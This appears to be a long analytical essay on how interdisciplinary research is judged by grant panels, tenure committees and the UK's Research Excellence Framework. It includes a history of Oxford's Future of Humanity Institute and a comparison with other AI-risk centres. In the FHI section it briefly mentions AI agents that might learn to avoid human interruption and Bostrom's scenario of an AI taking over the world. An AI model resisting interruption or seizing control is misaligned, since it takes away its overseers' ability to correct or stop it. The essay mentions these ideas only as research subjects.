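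Grant reviewers have a harder job than journal reviewers because the research hasn't been done yet. *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success* (Bromham, Dinnage and Hua, 2016) examined all 18,476 proposals to Australia's main competition for basic research from 2010 to 2014. Applicants had to choose research fields from a list of 1,238 and state what percentage of the project belonged to each. Bromham and colleagues turned these percentages into a score from 0, for a single field, to 1, for an even split between very distant fields.

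Broader proposals were less likely to be funded: the study's equation implies a success rate of 20.5 per cent for proposals that scored 0 for breadth and 14.7 per cent for those that scored 1. The pattern appeared in nearly every field and remained after Bromham and colleagues adjusted for the number of investigators and the type of university. They also considered whether averaging could explain it, as when people in a successful field team up with people in a less successful one. Averaging should have made broader proposals from the less successful fields more likely to be funded, but in most cases breadth didn't help those applicants.

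This doesn't prove that the reviewers were biased. Bromham and colleagues had no independent measure of quality, and they acknowledge that interdisciplinary proposals may differ in quality from narrower ones. Proposals that join distant fields are probably harder to write well. Their score also reflects what applicants said their projects were about, so it is closer to Xiang and colleagues' topic score than to their reference score.

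Later evidence suggests that the way funders organise reviews affects how interdisciplinary proposals fare. Most funders divide proposals among disciplinary panels, so a project that combines physics and chemistry competes against projects in pure physics or pure chemistry. COST, a European programme that funds research networks, pools all its proposals instead. Applicants name up to five research areas, and COST uses these to find reviewers with matching expertise. Seeber, Vlegels and Cattaneo (2022), in *Conditions that do or do not disadvantage interdisciplinary research proposals*, analysed 1,928 proposals to COST and found that interdisciplinarity had a negligible effect on their scores.

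The study did not compare COST with a similar programme that used panels, so the lack of a penalty could have other causes. For example, reviewers may expect breadth from a network because it is supposed to bring different people together. Seeber (2022), in *Not the Uglier Version of Anyone*, accepts that the result may not hold for grants to individuals or small teams. But the result is evidence against the idea that reviewers inevitably mark interdisciplinary proposals down.

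The Australian Research Council also changed its process after Bromham and colleagues' study. Applicants can now label a proposal as interdisciplinary, and the Council recruits assessors with interdisciplinary expertise, according to *Interdisciplinary projects*, its written answer to a senator. In 2017, 18.5 per cent of proposals with this label won funding, compared with 18.7 per cent of all proposals. Interdisciplinary projects made up 59 per cent of those funded, so about 19.0 per cent of the other proposals must have succeeded.

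That gap is very small, but it is only weak evidence that the changes worked. The label covers most funded projects, so it must include many that combine closely related fields, whereas Bromham and colleagues found the largest penalty for projects that combine distant ones. The 2017 figures also cover all of the Council's programmes, while Bromham and colleagues studied only one.

Problems in a panel may start when each reviewer judges only the part of a proposal they understand. Oxley (2025), in *Partial and particularistic*, observed panels at a wide variety of funders and found that reviewers' assessments were partial in this way and tended towards "cognitive particularism", a preference for work that resembles one's own. Panel discussion sometimes made this worse. In the fraud project, a computer scientist might call the chatbot test routine while a psychologist calls the experiment small.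 Both could be right, yet the panel might never discuss whether combining the test and the experiment would reveal something new. Bammer, in *Why are interdisciplinary research proposals less likely to be funded?*, argues that disciplinary reviewers may be ill-equipped to judge how a project plans to integrate its fields.

Adding more reviewers is only a partial solution. Holbrook notes in *Peer Review of Team Science Research* that a large project may need 20 to 30 reviewers to cover every discipline, and that funders may not be able to recruit so many. Reviewers' authority also matters. They make the funding decision at the European Commission, but at the US National Science Foundation they only advise a programme officer, who makes the recommendation. An officer who values integration could therefore recommend a project that each specialist ranked second.

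FWO, the Flemish research funder, lets applicants choose an interdisciplinary panel. Its *Instruction Clip* tells panel members that each proposal gets three external reviews instead of two and that interdisciplinarity counts for 20 per cent of the score. This weighting gives applicants a reason to plan how they will combine their disciplines, as the National Academies recommended in 2015, but it also rewards applicants who describe integration well, whether or not they achieve it.

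Some funders have also tried asking applicants to review each other's proposals. In one such interdisciplinary competition, reviewers from outside a proposal's discipline gave slightly higher scores than those inside it, according to *Applicants as reviewers*. Outsiders may have been more open to the ideas, or they may have missed the flaws.

### Hiring, promotion and tenure

A rejected paper can go to another journal, but a researcher who is refused tenure usually has to leave the university. Colleagues in the same department and senior academics in the same discipline normally judge the tenure case first. A wider university committee may then review it, but Holbrook says that such committees rely heavily on the disciplinary experts' reports and, above all, on the candidate's peer-reviewed publications, ideally in the discipline's leading journals. That disadvantages people who publish elsewhere,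 and *How journal rankings can suppress interdisciplinary research* (2011) argues this by comparing innovation studies with business and management.

The clearest evidence of a penalty comes from Italy, where academics need a national qualification in a discipline before universities can appoint them as professors. *A New Take on the Categorical Imperative* (Fini, Jourdan and colleagues, 2023) analysed 55,497 applications to 174 disciplinary panels in 2012. It measured each candidate's fit with the discipline by the share of their articles in journals where its senior members published, and their past performance by the impact factors of the journals they had published in.

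| Candidate's past performance | Good fit with the discipline | Poor fit | Penalty for poor fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 31% qualified | 21% qualified | 32% |
| Stronger | 75% qualified | 38% qualified | 49% |

The percentages are the model's predictions for otherwise average candidates. The penalty was larger for candidates with strong records. If the panels had only doubted outsiders' competence, a strong record should have reduced the penalty. Fini and colleagues conclude that panels were protecting the discipline's identity, because a successful outsider is more likely to change it.

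A less sinister explanation is that panels may have reasonably ignored high scores earned in other disciplines. Someone who publishes in leading medical journals and applies to qualify in philosophy will have a high performance score, but it is little evidence of their ability in philosophy. The measure also can't distinguish a person who combines two disciplines from one who has applied to the wrong discipline. However, the penalty for strong outsiders was greater when the panel members published in the discipline's most typical journals. A lottery chose the panel members, so the quality of the candidates is less likely to explain this, although disciplines also differ in how alike their members are.

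People who work across disciplines may face similar difficulties from the start of their careers. In *Interdisciplinary PhDs face barriers to top university placement within their disciplines*, academics whose doctoral work scored 0.1 higher on Rao-Stirling diversity, a measure of interdisciplinarity, had 10 to 13 per cent lower odds of a first post at a top-5-per-cent university. This was true in four of the study's five broad fields. The exception was mathematics and computing, but people with doctorates from the best universities were at a disadvantage there too. Interdisciplinary work at an AI centre may therefore pose a greater career risk to a young political scientist than to a young computer scientist.

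*Slow convergence* (Berkes, Marion and colleagues, 2024) followed 154,021 people with biomedical doctorates. Half of the 1 per cent whose early papers were the most interdisciplinary had stopped publishing within about eight years. It took more than 20 years for half of the moderately interdisciplinary researchers to stop. Papers that drew more on other disciplines were less likely to have very few citations, so poor citation doesn't seem to be the reason they stopped. Some of these people may have left for good jobs in industry, which would be a loss to universities but not necessarily to science. In AI, many of those who leave academia continue the same research at a company or a government institute.

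Researchers seem to adapt. In Berkes and colleagues' data, people who began with very interdisciplinary work narrowed over time, while those who began narrowly broadened. For *Interdisciplinary Research, Tenure Review, and Guardians of the Disciplinary Order* (2025), Mäkinen, Evans and McFarland interviewed 59 people at a prestigious private university, including department chairs, centre directors and academics without tenure. They found that department members defended keeping interdisciplinary research out of the years before tenure. This is a problem for centres that rely on students and postdoctoral researchers to combine disciplines, as the Biotech Center did, because these people have the most to lose.

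### The UK's Research Excellence Framework

The UK government's funding bodies also judge whole departments. Every few years, in the Research Excellence Framework (REF), panels of academics grade the research that universities submit, and the funding bodies use the grades to distribute money. *Does the perceived quality of interdisciplinary research vary between fields?* (Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues, 2023) puts the amount at about £14 billion over seven years for English universities alone.

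Each article goes to one of 34 subject panels. Two assessors agree on a grade from one star (nationally recognised) to four stars (world-leading) for originality, significance and rigour, and the whole panel then approves it. The assessors must ignore the journal's reputation, and most panels don't allow them to look at citations. In principle, the panels are more generous to interdisciplinary articles than a tenure committee is, because an article needs to meet the standards of originality and significance of only one of its fields, and a panel can ask another for advice.

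Thelwall and colleagues tested how much the choice of panel matters. When co-authors work at different universities, each university can submit the same article, sometimes to different panels. This happened to 8,015 articles in the 2021 exercise. Two panels gave the same article the same grade 58.9 per cent of the time. Thelwall and colleagues estimate that two panels would agree about 53 per cent of the time on a typical article submitted by only one university, and that two independent gradings within a single panel would agree about 70 per cent of the time. Two articles picked at random would get the same grade 38.5 per cent of the time.

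The 53 per cent is worryingly low for an exercise that distributes so much money, but the comparison with 70 per cent is unreliable. Most panels noticed when they had received an article twice and gave both copies the same grade, so their figures don't measure independent judgement. The 70 per cent comes from only 44 archaeology articles, which the panel apparently didn't check for duplicates. Thelwall and colleagues themselves call the inferences tenuous.

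Some panels also tended to give higher grades than others to the articles they shared. These are the results for subjects that an AI centre might cover:

| Panel | Comparisons with other panels | Grades that differed | Average difference when they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics and international studies | 156 | 87 | −0.33 |
| Economics | 275 | 137 | −0.15 |
| Law | 99 | 54 | +0.04 |
| Sociology | 228 | 139 | +0.04 |
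| Computer science | 524 | 230 | +0.17 |

For a university, the advantage of sending its AI governance papers to computer science instead of politics is smaller than it looks. If we include the articles on which panels agreed, computer science graded only about 0.07 stars higher than the panels it shared articles with, and politics about 0.18 stars lower. Each panel also shared articles with a different mix of other panels, so the table doesn't show how computer scientists and political scientists would grade the same paper.

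Fear of a penalty may affect universities more than the penalty itself. Thelwall and colleagues cite a review of REF 2014 that found no evidence that interdisciplinary research had done worse, but some evidence that universities had avoided submitting it. The organisers set up an advisory panel on interdisciplinary research for REF 2021, and the panel concluded in its final report that the new measures had supported fair assessment. But the panel was partly judging its own advice, and its chair, Athene Donald, admitted that not everything had worked as well as hoped. In particular, the system for flagging interdisciplinary work was not well understood, according to Research Professional News' *Athene Donald says REF 2021 processes for flagging interdisciplinary research*.

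Two changes for the 2029 exercise could help interdisciplinary centres. *Notes arising from UoA33 subject association meetings March 2026* (MeCCSA, 2026), from a media and cultural studies association, mentions an option to submit work to more than one panel. The association's members wanted to know the limits and complained that universities entering only one subject couldn't use the option. The guidance also lists policy summaries, reports, software and datasets as eligible outputs, according to the British International Studies Association (BISA, 2026). An AI centre could therefore get credit for a testing tool or a report to a regulator without first turning it into a journal article.

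### Impact case studies

The REF also grades the effects of research outside universities. Departments submit impact case studies, which are short accounts of how particular research changed something, such as a law, a medical treatment or a company's product. Panels judge the change by its reach (how many people or organisations it affected) and its significance (how much difference it made). According to Ulster University, this part of the REF, now called "Engagement and Impact", will count for 25 per cent of the overall score in 2029.

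Case studies should suit integrated research, because a panel judging whether research changed a law has little reason to care which disciplines it came from. *Do bibliometrics introduce gender, institutional or interdisciplinary biases into research evaluations?* (2022) argues that citations are probably less useful for judging interdisciplinary work, because people outside universities often decide its value. But case studies don't require integration, so work from a single discipline can do equally well in them.

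Case studies can easily mislead an outsider about how influential a centre is, because universities choose which ones to submit. Suppose one centre advises the government 40 times and succeeds once, while another advises it four times and succeeds three times. If each submits only its best example, they will look equally influential. Several centres can also claim credit for the same change. If three of them recommended a rule that the ministry was already drafting, all three could accurately describe their advice and the rule that followed without showing whether the ministry would have adopted the rule anyway.

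The success of research on AI risk is also hard to demonstrate, because it often consists of preventing something. A centre that persuades a developer to delay a dangerous model can't show that it prevented an accident, and the developer may not want to discuss the delay. Helping to write a new standard is easier to document, even if nobody follows the standard. Departments that depend on case studies therefore have an incentive to favour visible changes over important ones.

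### Judging a whole centre

A funder deciding whether to renew a centre needs to know more than the quality of its individual papers. In the National Academies' *Outcomes and Impacts of Convergence*, Leahey distinguishes the effects of interdisciplinary research on individuals, on teams or publications, and on whole organisations. These effects can conflict, since a project may produce a well-cited paper and still damage the career of the person who wrote it.

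An evaluator could easily reach opposite conclusions about either of two imaginary centres, depending on the method of evaluation. The first spends ten years creating a new field that applies the methods of air accident investigation to failures of AI systems. It publishes 30 papers and trains 12 doctoral students, who go on to teach the subject elsewhere. The second persuades a government, in a confidential briefing, to require a new safety test.

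| Method | Centre that created a field | Centre that wrote the briefing |
|---|---|---|
| Publication counts | Unproductive, at least at first | Produced nothing |
| Expert review | Depends on who the experts are | Good, if the reviewers may read the briefing |
| Comparison groups | Possibly no better than others | Can't tell |
| Tracing of contributions | Important, but perhaps not the only founder | Influential, if the records exist |

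Counting interdisciplinary work takes little effort. *Novel approach for tracking interdisciplinary research productivity using institutional databases*, for example, automatically sorted 10,106 grant proposals and classed 24 per cent as interdisciplinary because their investigators came from different departments. That doesn't show whether the investigators combined their disciplines. A count of papers would credit the accident centre with only 30, even if its former students and their colleagues wrote hundreds more elsewhere. Scores for the diversity of a paper's citations could even fall as the field succeeds, because once a database has a category for AI accident research, papers that used to cite three fields will appear to cite one.

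Expert reviewers can recognise a good idea before anyone cites it, but the funder has to find suitable experts. Holbrook describes a similar difficulty with astrobiology, which combines biology, geology and physics to study the origins of life. Astrobiologists could reasonably object that outsiders aren't their peers, but in a young field the insiders may all be the founders' friends and former students. A sensible panel for the accident centre would include air accident investigators and machine learning researchers who had never worked with the centre, plus one or two people from the new field. To judge the briefing, the funder would need reviewers with security clearance, many of whom work for the government that received it.

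Comparison groups, such as the ordinary grants in the tobacco study, work badly for a new field. The more the centre succeeds in getting outsiders to take up accident research, the less effective it looks beside them. Comparison is also hard for briefings, because an evaluator would have to find similar decisions that officials made without a briefing, and the briefed decision may be the only one of its kind.

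Tracing starts with a change and works backwards through documents and interviews to find out what caused it. Suppose the centre briefed officials on 3 March, recommending that a model should fail the safety test if it succeeds at more than 20 per cent of certain tasks, and the government adopted that limit in May. If a government draft from February already contains the limit, it didn't come from the briefing. If the limit first appears in a draft from 5 March, the centre probably had some influence, and the evidence is stronger if that draft repeats an arithmetical mistake from the briefing. The evaluator would then check whether a company or another institute had suggested the same limit that week.

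The same approach works for the accident centre, using early course lists, acknowledgements in papers and the careers of former students. But new fields often have several founders, so the centre may only have made this field start sooner.

Tracing takes a lot of time and, like impact case studies, can mislead if the evaluator looks only at successes. One remedy is to pick ten of the centre's briefings at random and trace what happened to each, including any that officials ignored. The centre would need to keep dated copies of everything it sent, so the funder should ask it to do this when it opens.

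## The Future of Humanity Institute, 2005–2024

Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) studied humanity's long-term prospects, including the risks of AI, for 19 years. Few university centres on AI risk have such a long record. Anders Sandberg, who worked there from 2006 until it closed, wrote its final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024). The journalist Tom Ough wrote about it in a book chapter, *The Misfit Prodigy* (2025), and a magazine article, *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. Sandberg warns that his account is neither unbiased nor complete. Ough is more independent, but most of the people he interviewed had worked at FHI, and the magazine discloses that it receives money from FHI's largest donor.

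### A three-year project in a philosophy faculty

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI at Oxford in 2005. Its initial funding, enough to pay a few people for three years, was a small part of a gift of more than £70 million to the university from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur. The money came through what is now the Oxford Martin School, a group of interdisciplinary institutes that encouraged its members to influence policy. But FHI was based in the Faculty of Philosophy, which handled its hiring and grants.

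FHI's researchers came from philosophy, computer science, mathematics and economics. Bostrom told Ough that he wanted people who could work in areas without a clear method and ideally already knew several fields. Bostrom himself had studied philosophy, mathematics, AI, physics and computational neuroscience. Sandberg had a doctorate in computational neuroscience, and Toby Ord, another early recruit, had moved from computer science to philosophy. FHI mostly hired people who already knew a second field, unlike the Biotech Center, where students learned one on the job.

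FHI's staff didn't have to teach. They held few planning meetings and met mainly to discuss ideas. Contracts lasted two or three years, and Sandberg estimates that FHI offered an extension to about 30 per cent of the people it hired. He says Oxford made it almost impossible to dismiss anyone, so short contracts allowed FHI to take a chance on unusual candidates. Short contracts probably also put off established academics, who would have had to give up a permanent post.

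This informality suited a group of four better than the 40 or so people who worked there at its peak. Sandberg says that a growing organisation has to replace its early informal structure gradually, and that FHI "somewhat failed" to do so.

### How the work on AI began

In its first years FHI worked mainly on the ethics of human enhancement, such as using drugs to improve memory. Its members discussed AI but did little academic research on it. In 2009 Bostrom began a book about existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of permanently losing humanity's potential. The chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014), which warned that people might be unable to control an AI much more intelligent than themselves.

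A study group at FHI discussed the drafts and also wrote papers. FHI held its first conference on AI in January 2011, where Bostrom's early manuscript circulated and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the new company DeepMind, gave a talk. FHI hired Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012 to do technical research on AI safety. FHI's members began publishing at AI conferences, partly to persuade the many AI researchers who doubted that there was any real science in the subject.

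FHI's staff also came to think that a technical solution wouldn't be enough, because developers might not use it. In 2017 Allan Dafoe joined to set up a programme on AI governance. It became FHI's largest team and left Oxford in 2021 as the Centre for the Governance of AI.

FHI's official mission, to study "big-picture questions" for humanity, was as broad as any of the themes Rhoten criticised. But its AI work grew out of one specific problem that several people wanted to solve, and FHI hired specialists after identifying it. In that respect, the AI work resembled the working groups at synthesis centres.

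### Testing three papers for integration

The clearest case of integration among FHI's papers is about natural hazards rather than AI. In 2019 Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall estimated an upper limit on the risk that such hazards would drive humanity extinct. Fossils show how long humans have survived, which suggests that the risk is low. But if humans had died out, nobody would be here to study the fossils, so anyone who looks is bound to find a record of survival, even if humans survived by luck. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect, and Bostrom had worked on such effects before he founded FHI. The paper passes the removal test because the estimate depends on the fossils, and a reader needs the philosophy to tell whether it is far too low.

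On the technical side, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) is about how to build a system that people can interrupt without its learning to avoid the interruptions. Philosophers at FHI had given reasons to worry about this, arguing that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal and that many goals would lead it to behave dangerously. But the paper's mathematical results about learning algorithms would hold even if all those arguments were wrong, so the paper fails the removal test. This may be too harsh, because the test gives little credit to a discipline that supplies only the question, and without the philosophy the question might not have occurred to anyone.

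*Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is an early paper on AI governance. It models several teams racing to build a powerful AI, each of which can go faster by taking fewer precautions. If the winner takes everything, the teams have reason to choose speed over safety. The method is game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Without it, the paper would offer only a plausible worry. But the paper applies this method from economics to a problem in AI without using any computer science, and the same equations would describe drug companies cutting their trials short. A more integrated version might use engineers' estimates of how long safety testing takes.

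Three papers are too few to show how integrated FHI's research was overall. FHI's *Archived Papers* provides a little more evidence, listing 26 technical reports on subjects from insurance to space travel, 12 of which have only one author. These reports aren't a fair sample, because FHI used them for work that was too short, too technical or too unusual for a journal. But the single-author reports fit Bostrom's hiring policy, because if one person combines two disciplines in a report, that person must have understood both.

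### How money shaped the research

At first FHI had only three paid researchers besides Bostrom and had to take whatever grants it could get. Its first major project, funded by the European Union from 2006 to 2008, was on human enhancement. Sandberg says the staff delivered what the grant required while keeping some time for the questions they cared about most.

By its own count, FHI produced 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and book chapters, and five books between November 2005 and July 2007. This was about two journal papers a month, although unpaid associates may have written some of them. Sandberg says that FHI may have done a fair amount of this work to satisfy grants rather than because it was relevant. An evaluator who counted papers would therefore have rated FHI highly at a time when its own members worried that it lacked focus.

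Money from industry also took FHI away from its main interests. Between 2013 and 2016 it received £0.9 million from Amlin, a company that insures other insurers. Insurance companies rely on a few shared models of catastrophes such as hurricanes, so a mistake in one model could hurt many of them at once. Amlin brought this problem to FHI and they worked on it together, which makes the project transdisciplinary in the OECD's sense. In 2015 the project produced a scoring system for this kind of risk. Sandberg calls the work useful but "not a natural fit", and FHI later handed it over to another institute at Oxford.

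After *Superintelligence* was published, FHI found it much easier to raise money. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that shared FHI's concern about catastrophic risks, gave it £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018 with few conditions. Staff could set up their own teams, including one on biological risks, and felt less pressure to publish in journals.

A drawback of this freedom was that research could stay in private documents without outside review, because a funder who already agrees with an institute's priorities may not insist on review. In 2019 staff listed threats to FHI's survival and voted on them. According to Ough, one suggestion was that too much of the research stayed in private Google documents and so had little influence. It got ten votes, and the most popular suggestion got 15. There is no count of papers for these years to compare with the early one, so it isn't clear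 whether FHI published less.

### Why Oxford closed it

The Faculty of Philosophy stopped FHI from raising money or hiring in 2020, with some exceptions. Much of Open Philanthropy's second grant remained unspent. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024. FHI blamed "administrative headwinds" in its closing statement.

FHI's staff thought the faculty's rules made their work impossible. One administrator counted 308 emails to get a small grant into FHI's account after the funder and the university had both approved it. During the pandemic, FHI's forecasters wanted to warn the whole world about a possible second wave of COVID-19, and a donor offered to pay for the work. They couldn't expand the project, partly because the grant would have paid for software engineers from outside the university.

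The restriction on senior staff was the most damaging for an interdisciplinary institute. Sandberg says it was nearly impossible to hire senior people whose discipline belonged to another faculty. FHI could take on junior researchers and students from law, engineering or medicine, but could rarely appoint a professor of computer science to lead them. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told Ough that the faculty's philosophers valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, whereas FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". Bostrom complained of a "pressure to conform", according to Cherwell's *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*.

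The university has said very little. The chair of the faculty declined to comment to Ough, and Oxford answered his detailed questions with a general statement that it had closed FHI after considering the best structures for its research. It called the decision "difficult" in another statement, quoted in *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*. Bostrom says officials told him the university lacked the operational capacity to manage FHI. Oxford hasn't contradicted him or explained the freeze.

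The best evidence for the faculty's side comes from people who worked at FHI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who used to manage it, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Staff travelled without risk assessments, and the faculty had to pay for a SIM card that FHI had bought for a guest and forgotten to cancel. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021. He wrote to Bostrom that he delegated badly and had put his own research before FHI's relationship with the university. Sandberg admits that FHI didn't invest enough in university politics. When it asked Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor for more autonomy, the request was poorly received.

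Ough suggests the arrangement was awkward because FHI had outgrown the faculty. That seems wrong if he means staff. FHI had about 40 people at its peak, while Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy entered the equivalent of 98 full-time researchers in REF 2021, according to its *Research Excellence Framework (REF)*. But 40 people, many of them non-philosophers on contracts that kept expiring, would have been a lot of work for a small administrative office.

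The faculty doesn't seem to have objected to FHI's subject matter. The Global Priorities Institute, which asked similarly large questions in the same faculty but published in a more conventional academic style, outlived FHI. Within four months of the closure, Oxford also announced a new AI lab in the faculty. In its REF 2014 submission, the faculty listed FHI among five centres responsible for a very significant part of its impact, and in 2021 it submitted a case study on Bostrom's AI research. The most likely explanation for the closure is that slow rules and poor relations made each other worse. A new centre could settle who controls its hiring before it joins a faculty, and make someone senior responsible for maintaining good relations there.

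### Which of its claims have independent support

Sandberg's report is the source for many claims about FHI's success, and some of them are easier to confirm than others.

| Claim | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|
| *Superintelligence* reached a wide public | Strong. Oxford reported sales of over 250,000 copies, and Bill Gates and Sam Altman praised the book |
| FHI influenced policy | Mixed. Boris Johnson quoted Ord's book *The Precipice* at the United Nations, but a quotation isn't a change in policy |
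| FHI invented many of the field's basic concepts | Partial. Some of them are older than FHI |
| University bureaucracy wore FHI down | Former staff agree, though several also blame FHI. Oxford has given no detailed account |
| FHI extended about 30 per cent of contracts | None |

The sales figure comes from Oxford's case study for REF 2021, in which the university also claimed that FHI's work had led to new policy on AI. Oxford had a financial interest in making the case look good, so this isn't fully independent support. In an earlier REF case study, *Predicting and Understanding Risks to Our Future Life*, the university claimed "considerable impact on policy" and pointed to Bostrom's many invitations to advisory roles, but invitations alone aren't evidence that policymakers used the work.

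FHI's researchers brought with them some of the concepts that Sandberg credits to the institute. He lists "existential risks" and "astronomical waste" (the value that humanity loses by delaying the settlement of space) among the ideas that FHI produced, but his own footnotes date Bostrom's papers on them to 2002 and 2003, before FHI existed. He also credits FHI with exploratory engineering, which uses known physics to work out what future technology could do, but Eric Drexler was already a pioneer of it when he joined in 2011. FHI may have helped these ideas to spread. Other concepts do date from its time, such as the "unilateralist's curse", the danger that when any one of many well-meaning people can act alone, the one who most overestimates the benefits will go ahead.

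Sandberg says that a 2021 paper on measures against COVID-19, led by FHI's Jan Brauner, became one of the ten most widely referenced in the history of the journal *Science*. He gives no source, and the claim is very unlikely to be true if he means academic citations, since the journal's most-cited papers have tens of thousands.

### Critics of its ideas, culture and conduct

Carla Cremer, a former research scholar at FHI, told Ough that a good part of its research was of low quality and perhaps even harmful. She objects to dividing existential risks into separate categories such as AI, pandemics and climate change, because the same institutions and incentives can produce several of them. For example, factory farms make money for a few companies but expose everyone to the risk of new diseases. A team that only designs better protective equipment leaves that incentive in place. FHI usually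 replied that a small institute was unlikely to get quick results by tackling such deep causes. That is a fair point about priorities, but it doesn't answer the objection that FHI misunderstood the risks.

Seth Baum, of another research group on catastrophic risk, thinks Bostrom's most famous example is out of date. In it, someone tells a very powerful AI to make paperclips, and it turns the Earth into paperclip factories. Baum sees AI developing into many systems rather than a single one that takes over the world. But he hesitates to call the forecast a mistake, since Bostrom made it before there was much AI to study, and he says FHI backed up its fame with serious research.

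Other critics reject FHI's values. Biopolitical Times' *End of the Future of Humanity* describes FHI's ideas as "an interlocking bouquet of pernicious ideologies", including genetic enhancement, effective altruism (a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good) and longtermism (the view that protecting the long-term future is a key moral priority). This disagreement is mainly about ethics, so better data on FHI's output wouldn't resolve it. But if everyone at an interdisciplinary institute shares an unusual moral outlook, they may overlook the same objections despite their different training.

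FHI's working culture also had problems. In Sandberg's report, Bostrom praises the heroism of an administrator, Tanya Singh, who worked 21 or 22 hours a day for weeks at a time. An institute that depends on such hours is badly run or badly understaffed. Cremer calls Bostrom's leadership autocratic and thinks it kept him from noticing that things were going wrong.

The most serious criticism of Bostrom's conduct concerns an email he sent to a mailing list in 1996, when he was 23. He wrote that black people were "more stupid than whites", said he thought this was true, and used a racial slur. In January 2023 he learned that a critic, Émile Torres, was likely to publish the email, so he published it himself with an apology. He called the email disgusting, but added that whether genes contribute to differences in ability between groups was outside his expertise. Torres and others took this as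 evidence that longtermism was a form of eugenics, and some of FHI's own staff disapproved of the apology. Oxford suspended Bostrom while it investigated. In August 2023 the university told him that it didn't consider him a racist and thought his apology sincere.

The freeze began more than two years before the email became public, so the email can't explain it. The email may have made it harder for FHI to find allies in its last year, although Bostrom says the university denied that it played any part in the closure. FHI had lost another source of support in late 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried's businesses collapsed in fraud. He had been planning large donations to causes like FHI's, and some FHI staff had travelled to the Bahamas to meet his team.

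### What spin-offs and alumni can show

FHI often tried to start a field rather than dominate it. Sandberg describes field-building as persuading other people that a topic is worth studying, showing that progress is possible, writing research agendas, founding organisations and attracting money. Once a topic was well established, FHI would ideally leave it to others.

There is good evidence that FHI helped to start several organisations. The Centre for the Governance of AI began as one of its teams. AI Impacts, which collects experts' forecasts about AI, grew out of a project by Katja Grace, Owain Evans and others. Dozens of FHI's former staff now work at AI companies, think tanks and government agencies, according to Ough. One of them, Jan Leike, later helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers of every major language model have used to train their models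 on people's judgements of the models' answers.

FHI's contribution to these careers is much harder to determine. Leike helped to create the method after his time at FHI, and he might have done so without going there. FHI chose people who were already talented and interested in its subjects, so their later success may be partly a selection effect. It also produced many alumni simply because most contracts weren't extended. A list of the successful ones leaves out anyone who learned little there or gave up on the subject. Nobody seems to have compared the young researchers on its two-year scholars' programme, which began in 2018, with applicants who narrowly missed a place.

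It is similarly unclear how much credit FHI deserves for the organisations. Sandberg acknowledges that FHI was often not the only early group in a field, and that outside associates sometimes did most of the work of building it. Ough thinks that AI governance would have appeared without FHI, but later and with fewer experts. This is plausible, since lawyers and political scientists were bound to notice progress in AI eventually. But it is one journalist's judgement, and he doesn't estimate how much later the field would have appeared.

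More influence isn't necessarily better, either. Sam Altman, who went on to run OpenAI, called Bostrom's *Superintelligence* the best thing he had seen on the risks of AI. Ough points out that people like Altman might have been less aware of the power of advanced AI if Bostrom had described it less vividly. The book could have persuaded some readers to make AI safer and others to build it sooner. Bostrom says it is too early to tell whether FHI was a success.

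## Other university centres working on AI risk

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) fell out with its faculty largely over who could hire people and spend money. Other bodies that study AI risk have different arrangements, and five of them make a useful comparison:

- The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), at Cambridge, studies threats that could wipe out humanity or cause civilisation to collapse, including pandemics, environmental damage and AI.
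- The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), also at Cambridge, studies how AI affects society and how it compares with human and animal intelligence.
- The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), at Berkeley, works mainly on technical AI safety. The computer scientist Stuart Russell founded it in 2016.
- The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is the former FHI team that left Oxford in 2021 and became an independent non-profit.
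- The Alan Turing Institute, in London, is the UK's national institute for data science and AI. Most of its work has been on using AI, in fields such as health and defence, and only some of it concerns risk.

### Who can hire

In November 2023, Cambridge launched the Institute for Technology and Humanity to house CSER, CFI and a third centre. The university employs their staff. When CSER needed a new director in late 2024, the School of Arts and Humanities handled questions about applications, according to CSER's *Director (Fixed term)*. CSER's position resembles FHI's, since CSER also needs epidemiologists and people who understand software.

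CSER has found it hard to keep a director. According to *University of Cambridge*, the Future of Life Institute's record of a $1 million grant, the charity's support allowed CSER to fund the post for five years. The historian Matthew Connelly became director in July 2023, but by November 2024 he was leaving for Columbia University and CSER was advertising for a successor. The new post was initially for one year, and CSER hoped to make it permanent if its new master's degree in global risk succeeded.

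S. M. Amadae, a political scientist with a tenured post in Helsinki, became director in March 2025, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Sonja Amadae*, and was still director in 2026. A one-year contract is much easier to accept if you have a permanent job to go back to. The advertisement offered the post as a secondment, which probably helped, but good candidates without tenure elsewhere may not have applied.

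Teaching gives a university a reason to keep paying for a post after a grant runs out. The Institute for Technology and Humanity announced that the three Cambridge centres have recently gained six academics who teach. CSER gained Charlotte Hammer, who studies infectious disease, and Alexandru Marcoci, who studies AI's effects on democratic institutions. CFI gained a specialist in how people use computers and a researcher on the psychology of moral decisions. These posts let the centres employ people from several disciplines without persuading a biology or psychology department to take them. But teaching takes time away from research, and FHI's staff didn't have to teach.

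CHAI has the opposite problem to FHI. Berkeley's departments appoint CHAI's professors, most of whom are computer scientists, so it can easily work with senior people in machine learning. But it could only add a professor of law if a law school agreed to appoint the same person. GovAI needs no department's approval and can hire a lawyer or an economist whenever it has the money, but it can't offer tenure or award degrees, so people who want a conventional academic career eventually have to leave.

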